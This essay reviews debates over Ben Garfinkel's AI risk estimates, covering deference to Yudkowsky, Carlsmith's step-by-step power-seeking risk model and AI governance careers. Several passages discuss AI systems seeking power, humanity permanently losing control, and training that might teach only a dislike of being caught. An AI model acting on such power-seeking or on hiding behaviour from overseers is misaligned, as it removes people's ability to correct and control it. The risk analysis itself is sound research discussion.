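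FCCC's best point was that people can count the same evidence twice when they share their confidence without their reasons. For example, one person might know arguments A and B and be 90% confident of a claim, while another knows A, B and C and is 80% confident. If neither gives reasons, the second person may move towards 90%, wrongly assuming that the first knows something extra.

The effect can be large. Suppose both people start from even odds, and A and B each triple the odds in favour. The first person, who knows only A and B, reaches 9 to 1, or 90%. The second also knows C, which counts against the claim and lowers the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second person then treats the first person's 9 to 1 as new evidence, the odds become 36 to 1, or about 97%. The second person is now more confident than either was before, though nobody has learned anything new. A community whose members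 keep updating on each other's conclusions could become very confident in the same way.

MichaelA and FCCC ended up fairly close. MichaelA proposed that a number with reasons is typically better than a number alone, which is typically better than a vague phrase. He asked whether FCCC was essentially just saying that it helps to give reasons, and FCCC replied, "Basically, yeah." FCCC still saw little point in updating on an unexplained number from someone whose accuracy was unknown. MichaelA answered that accuracy comes in degrees, so the size of the update should too.

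### Criticism by podcast

Garfinkel had given many of his reasons aloud, which made them harder to check. Søren Elverlin strongly recommended the interview but thought it a poor format for close criticism. In *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, Elverlin (2020) explained that speakers find it hard to qualify every statement carefully, and that at several points he wasn't sure he had understood Garfinkel. He added that listeners had no references to the exact passages Garfinkel was criticising, and that there were too many arguments to answer briefly. Elverlin's most serious charge was that a number of the arguments Garfinkel criticised don't appear in *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson about how suddenly AI would take off.

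Howie Lempel, the interviewer, agreed that podcasts have major disadvantages. He pointed to four written sources: the two slide decks, a set of notes on imagining the future of AI, and a detailed document on whether AI progress would be discontinuous. Elverlin had seen them but dismissed them early on, and now thought that might have been a mistake. Lempel conceded that the slides might also lack close analysis of the original texts, and that most listeners would hear the podcast and read nothing further.

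Elverlin's own reply was an 80-minute video, which Lempel said he probably wouldn't have time to watch. Both men had put a lot of work into the arguments, but in forms that made it hard for others to check them.

Katja Grace later wrote up her objections in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which sets out the argument for existential risk step by step before listing the gaps she saw in it. She had put the argument together from various reading and "countless conversations in the AI risk community". This may partly explain what Elverlin noticed. If people were convinced by arguments they had heard in conversation, a critic can't always cite a written version of them.

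### Deference to Yudkowsky

In June 2022, Garfinkel wrote about deference again, this time naming Yudkowsky. He argued in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) that people should be wary of giving Yudkowsky's estimates extra weight, because his record of predicting technological risks was mixed at best and he tended to be overconfident. Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to cause human extinction in the near term, and had thought his own team could build AGI before 2010. He had also been confident that AI progress would be very sudden, happen in one place and not need much computing power.

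Garfinkel wrote most of the post after Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that presented humanity as almost certain to die soon. He thought the essay's effect on readers was evidence of deference to Yudkowsky, because it contained no substantial new arguments and he couldn't imagine it having nearly as much impact if someone else had written it.

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, thought the post went much too far. In new fields, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim. He also thought the community's strong shift toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was better evidence than anything in the post. But that shift is good evidence only if the arguments persuaded people, and Garfinkel's complaint was that many had changed their views because of Yudkowsky himself.

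In reflections written after the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* had not properly supported its main claim. He had described the examples as cherry-picked but hadn't explained how he chose them. He had mostly written down the first ones that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. He still thought that influential thinkers' records deserve public discussion, and that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of how likely it is. He rejected the comparison between Yudkowsky's nanotechnology prediction and a silly school essay, because Yudkowsky had founded an organisation and spent years of his career on that belief. Garfinkel also found the prediction strikingly similar to what Yudkowsky was now predicting about AI.

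Ngo and Shah then argued about whether the exact probabilities matter, which was close to the question Kokotajlo had raised in 2020. Ngo thought they rarely do, because other uncertainties in a decision about AI safety grants would usually outweigh even a twofold overestimate by Yudkowsky. Shah replied that people who have to choose between causes need the numbers. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at around 99.99%. At that figure, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one possible future out of 10,000, so the work loses nearly all its value, whereas at Shah's own figure of under 50% it loses less than half.

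Ngo answered with a calculation about a research organisation whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky's key claims are right. Say Yudkowsky gives them 90% and everyone else gives them 10%. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then give it 30% of the weight:

$$0.3 \times 0.45 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.205$$

This makes the organisation look only about twice as valuable as it does at 10%. Shah called this a crazy way to compare options because, under it, one option would hardly ever be more than ten times better than another, and there would then be little point in comparing causes.

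Ngo wanted people to work out what each coherent worldview recommends and divide their resources between the recommendations, rather than average probabilities. Shah thought this was reasonable, but people would still have to decide how much weight to give each worldview. He pointed out that cutting the weight on Yudkowsky's worldview from 0.5 to 0.3 would move a fifth of the resources elsewhere.

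## Risk estimates, priorities and careers in AI governance

A reader asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. Garfinkel put the chance at 0.1% to 1%. He thought this was at the low end for people working on long-term AI safety and governance, though not uniquely low. He also thought it was "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern".

Even risks this small can justify a lot of work because so much is at stake. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. If researchers could cut a 0.5% risk to 0.495%, they would save 400,000 lives in expectation. But even a large risk isn't worth working on if nobody can reduce it, and Garfinkel's views on priorities depended mostly on which risks people could reduce.

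### How the estimate compares

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risks, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at about 10%, at least ten times Garfinkel's figure. A reader asked whether Garfinkel was more optimistic than Ord in general. Garfinkel said the AI estimate was the only one he meaningfully disagreed with, though he would probably go lower on other man-made risks too, because it seemed really hard to kill virtually everyone and because societies have recovered from collapses such as the fall of Rome. This view was tentative, as he hadn't thought much about future biological weapons.

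MichaelA kept a database of existential risk estimates and told Garfinkel that his estimate of 0.1% to 1% was the second lowest in it, after one by James Fodor. The database held only the fairly few estimates that people had stated publicly. People who publish a number may well be more worried than those who don't, so the ranking is weak evidence about the field as a whole. MichaelA also asked whether the risk in Garfinkel's estimate came mostly from the classic scenario, slower failures, deliberate misuse or something else, but Garfinkel didn't give a breakdown.

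Garfinkel had said in the podcast that his risk estimate had fallen by an order of magnitude. SammyDMartin inferred that it had started at 1% to 10%, and suggested a rule of thumb of about 10% for people convinced by the classic argument and about 1% for people who reject it but still expect AI to become very powerful. Garfinkel found those numbers reasonable, though he noted that they were roughly his own. He thought the classic argument might support a much higher figure for anyone who fully accepted it, and that Ord had arrived at 10% by weighing several views. For example, someone might give the argument a one-in-five chance of being sound, and put the risk at 50% if it is and 0.5% if it isn't. Their overall estimate would be about 10%, even though the argument hadn't convinced them.

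### Later estimates

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, broke the question into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), a report he first released in April 2021. He published responses from Garfinkel and, eventually, eleven other reviewers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021). Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and all the steps must happen by 2070.

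| Step | Carlsmith | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build powerful AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 30% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 15% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 50% |
| Humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 30% |
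| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% |
| All six steps | 5% | 0.4% |

Garfinkel's total risk estimate is about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's, and the first and third steps account for nearly a factor of six of the difference. He expected the relevant AI systems to arrive later than Carlsmith did, and thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power.

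Multiplying steps in this way compounds errors if people set each probability a little too low or forget that the steps may share a cause. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, raised this worry. His own six figures multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Estimates across all the reviews ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, so the format did little to produce agreement. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to over 10%.

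Garfinkel's estimate also rose. In his interview with Hear This Idea, which seems to date from 2023, he put the risk for the century at a low to mid single-digit percentage. That is several times his 2020 estimate, but he didn't say what had changed his mind. He also said that nobody should hold such a number firmly. Forecasters agree on how to estimate the chance that a coin lands heads, but nobody knows what starting probability to use for an AI catastrophe or how far to move it on hearing, say, that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had harassed its users.

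Garfinkel compared the state of the arguments for AI risk to worries about honeybees. Someone who has never thought about bees dying out starts off unconcerned, becomes alarmed on learning that bees pollinate crops and are dying, and calms down on learning that most food doesn't depend on bees. A person at the middle stage has rational reasons to worry, and can even predict that further study will probably reassure them. He thought AI risk was at about that stage. More scrutiny would probably weaken the arguments, but there was perhaps a 10% chance that it would show them to be very strong. If the risk were 30% in that case and 0.1% otherwise, the estimate before that scrutiny should be about 3%, which is close to the one he gave.

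Garfinkel found reasons for both calm and concern in human evolution. Bergal had used evolution to show how training can produce unintended goals. Garfinkel pointed out that it has also left most people with a real aversion to killing, even though killing sometimes benefited their ancestors. The aversion extends to cases that evolution never covered. Drone operators suffer trauma, and few people would kill a chimpanzee for ten dollars, even in secret. Developers can also penalise violence far more consistently than evolution did. However, some people lack the aversion altogether, and others care about digital minds in distant galaxies, which nobody would have predicted from natural selection.

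Garfinkel's optimism depends on whether training that penalises violence produces a general dislike of it or only a dislike of being caught. Humans are a fairly encouraging example, but only one, and an AI system might learn quite differently.

### Priorities if progress is gradual

If AI progress is gradual, developers have more chances to catch dangerous faults, and accidents become a smaller share of the total risk. Garfinkel thought political instability and "bad attractor states", meaning bad arrangements that are hard to leave, would then matter relatively more. He also held the less common view that improving the future is probably more important than preventing extinction, leaving aside how hard each is, because the gap between a mediocre future and the best possible one is probably vast.

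Garfinkel expected AI's economic effects to take decades. Inventors built serious electric motors in the mid-19th century, but electricity did little for productivity until the early 20th. He gave a 50% to 75% chance that an economist in 2100 would credit AI with at least as much American productivity growth since 2010 as electricity brought between 1900 and 1940. Slow change leaves time to notice technical faults, but it also means that institutions will be adapting to AI for a long time and will have many chances to adapt badly.

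Elliot asked whether people today might have more influence over AI than anyone had over the rise of farming. Garfinkel replied that the early farming world was "anarchic", a term from international relations for a world with no authority above the separate groups. If farming gave one group an advantage, its neighbours had to adopt it too or lose out, even if they preferred hunting and gathering. He thought AI might be different if one political community became much stronger than the rest, or if machines kept values and institutions more stable than people do.

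Safety looked more tractable to Garfinkel than preventing bad political outcomes. Enough technical research would presumably make AI safe, even if the amount needed is very large. Preventing a bad political outcome might require international institutions far stronger than any that have ever existed, which research cannot guarantee. He therefore thought it at least plausible that safety and governance researchers should concentrate on sudden "brain in a box" scenarios, even though he considered them unlikely.

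Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sudden catastrophe has a 2% chance and a research programme could cut that chance by a hundredth, or 0.02 percentage points. Suppose also that lasting bad institutions have a 20% chance, and the same effort could cut that by one part in two thousand, or 0.01 points. The second programme would then remove half as much risk, even though the risk it addresses is ten times as large. But it would be the better choice if it were four times as effective as assumed, and nobody has measured effects like these.

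Garfinkel admitted to "some not-fully-worked-out discomfort" with the conclusion. He didn't explain it, but one good reason for unease is that it is easier to describe how research would help in a simple scenario than in a messy one, so researchers could mistake a simple story for a tractable problem. He was more comfortable recommending that people study how likely the various risks are and how much anyone can do about them. He added that some work helps in several scenarios, and that working on present-day problems builds skills and a reputation.

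In his later Hear This Idea interview, he was less hesitant. He put the chance that automated policing and the falling value of human labour would harm democracy at more than 10%, and the chance of a safety catastrophe lower. He still thought people concerned with AI's lasting effects should probably put safety first. Everyone wants AI systems to behave as intended, so if researchers find reliable ways to make systems safe, or to identify unsafe ones, developers will use them without a world government forcing them to. More safety research, more auditing and less rushed releases could make that outcome more likely.

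Competition can push companies to release AI systems too early. Garfinkel's example was Microsoft's hurried release of its Bing chatbot, which pushed Google to rush out a rival while both systems still made up facts. He couldn't imagine an American company releasing a product it thought had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but he found it much easier to imagine one ignoring a speculative 0.25% chance of a serious catastrophe. Forty independent releases at 0.25% each would carry a combined risk of nearly 10%, even if every company sincerely wanted its systems to be safe.

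### Advice on careers

Garfinkel gave career advice in only a few answers. When asked what people without a technical education could best do in AI safety or governance, he had no single recommendation because the answer depends on a person's interests, skills and experience. But he didn't think useful governance work required a strong technical background. He thought most of the topics under "AI Politics" and "AI Ideal Governance" in Allan Dafoe's research agenda didn't need one. Neither did anything in the Windfall Clause report, which Garfinkel co-wrote and which covers how AI companies might share extremely large profits.

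Garfinkel thought that nearly everyone in the field should understand the core concepts of machine learning. His examples were supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data), stochastic gradient descent (adjusting a model in many small steps to reduce its errors), and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). People could learn these without a scientific education, because the ideas mattered more than the mathematics. Some research and policy jobs would require deeper knowledge.

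Garfinkel recommended that general readers start with Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, or with the AI chapter of *The Precipice* if they were short of time. He thought *Superintelligence* was still important but a poor place to start. He suggested *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for computer scientists and Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* for social scientists.

Another questioner was sceptical of AI policy careers in government. They argued that governments might never lead AI development, because they can buy AI weapons from contractors and gain more economically by supporting domestic companies. They also argued that, although these careers look attractive if AI could cause wars, nobody had shown that working on AI was the best way to prevent war. The questioner suspected that effective altruists had adopted the argument about war as an extra reason to work on AI, without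 first asking how best to reduce war.

Garfinkel was fairly positive about government careers. Companies might go on doing most of the research, but he expected governments to become much more active once serious threats to security appeared. States would also be central to any political instability that AI caused, and to any lasting decisions about its design. Only they could impose binding safety rules or make international agreements, and they could spend sums on research that private companies couldn't match. He concluded that governments would matter in most scenarios where governance work was really useful. This answers the first doubt well but mostly doesn't address the second, because governments could be essential to preventing an AI-related war even if AI isn't the best place to start.

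### Governance work since the AMA

Events have since supported Garfinkel's expectation that governments would become more active. By the time he spoke to Hear This Idea, the United States was restricting China's access to advanced computer chips, and the European Union was working on its AI Act, a law that could force companies to take more care in developing and releasing AI systems. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to have independent experts do some of the safety testing before release.

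The questioner was right that companies would remain the main developers, but governments have still become involved. The White House commitments were not the binding regulation that Garfinkel thought only states could provide. Their value depends heavily on whether outside experts can find problems that the companies have missed or don't want to discuss.

That makes his advice about technical knowledge look somewhat dated for one part of the field. An auditor judging whether a company's tests would reveal a dangerous model needs to know much more than what an adversarial example is. Lawyers, political scientists and historians can still do plenty of governance work without that expertise, but they will increasingly depend on colleagues who have it.

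The combination of skills that Garfinkel described to Hear This Idea seems a better guide. He wanted people who knew how institutions work and what is politically feasible, understood the risks from much more advanced AI, and could trace how a decision made now would affect those risks. To show how hard the last part is, he asked whether it would be good or bad for safety if large American AI companies found it harder to buy smaller ones. He was fairly confident that fewer than ten people in the world both understood in practice how US legislation is drafted and had thought a great deal about the risks from AGI.
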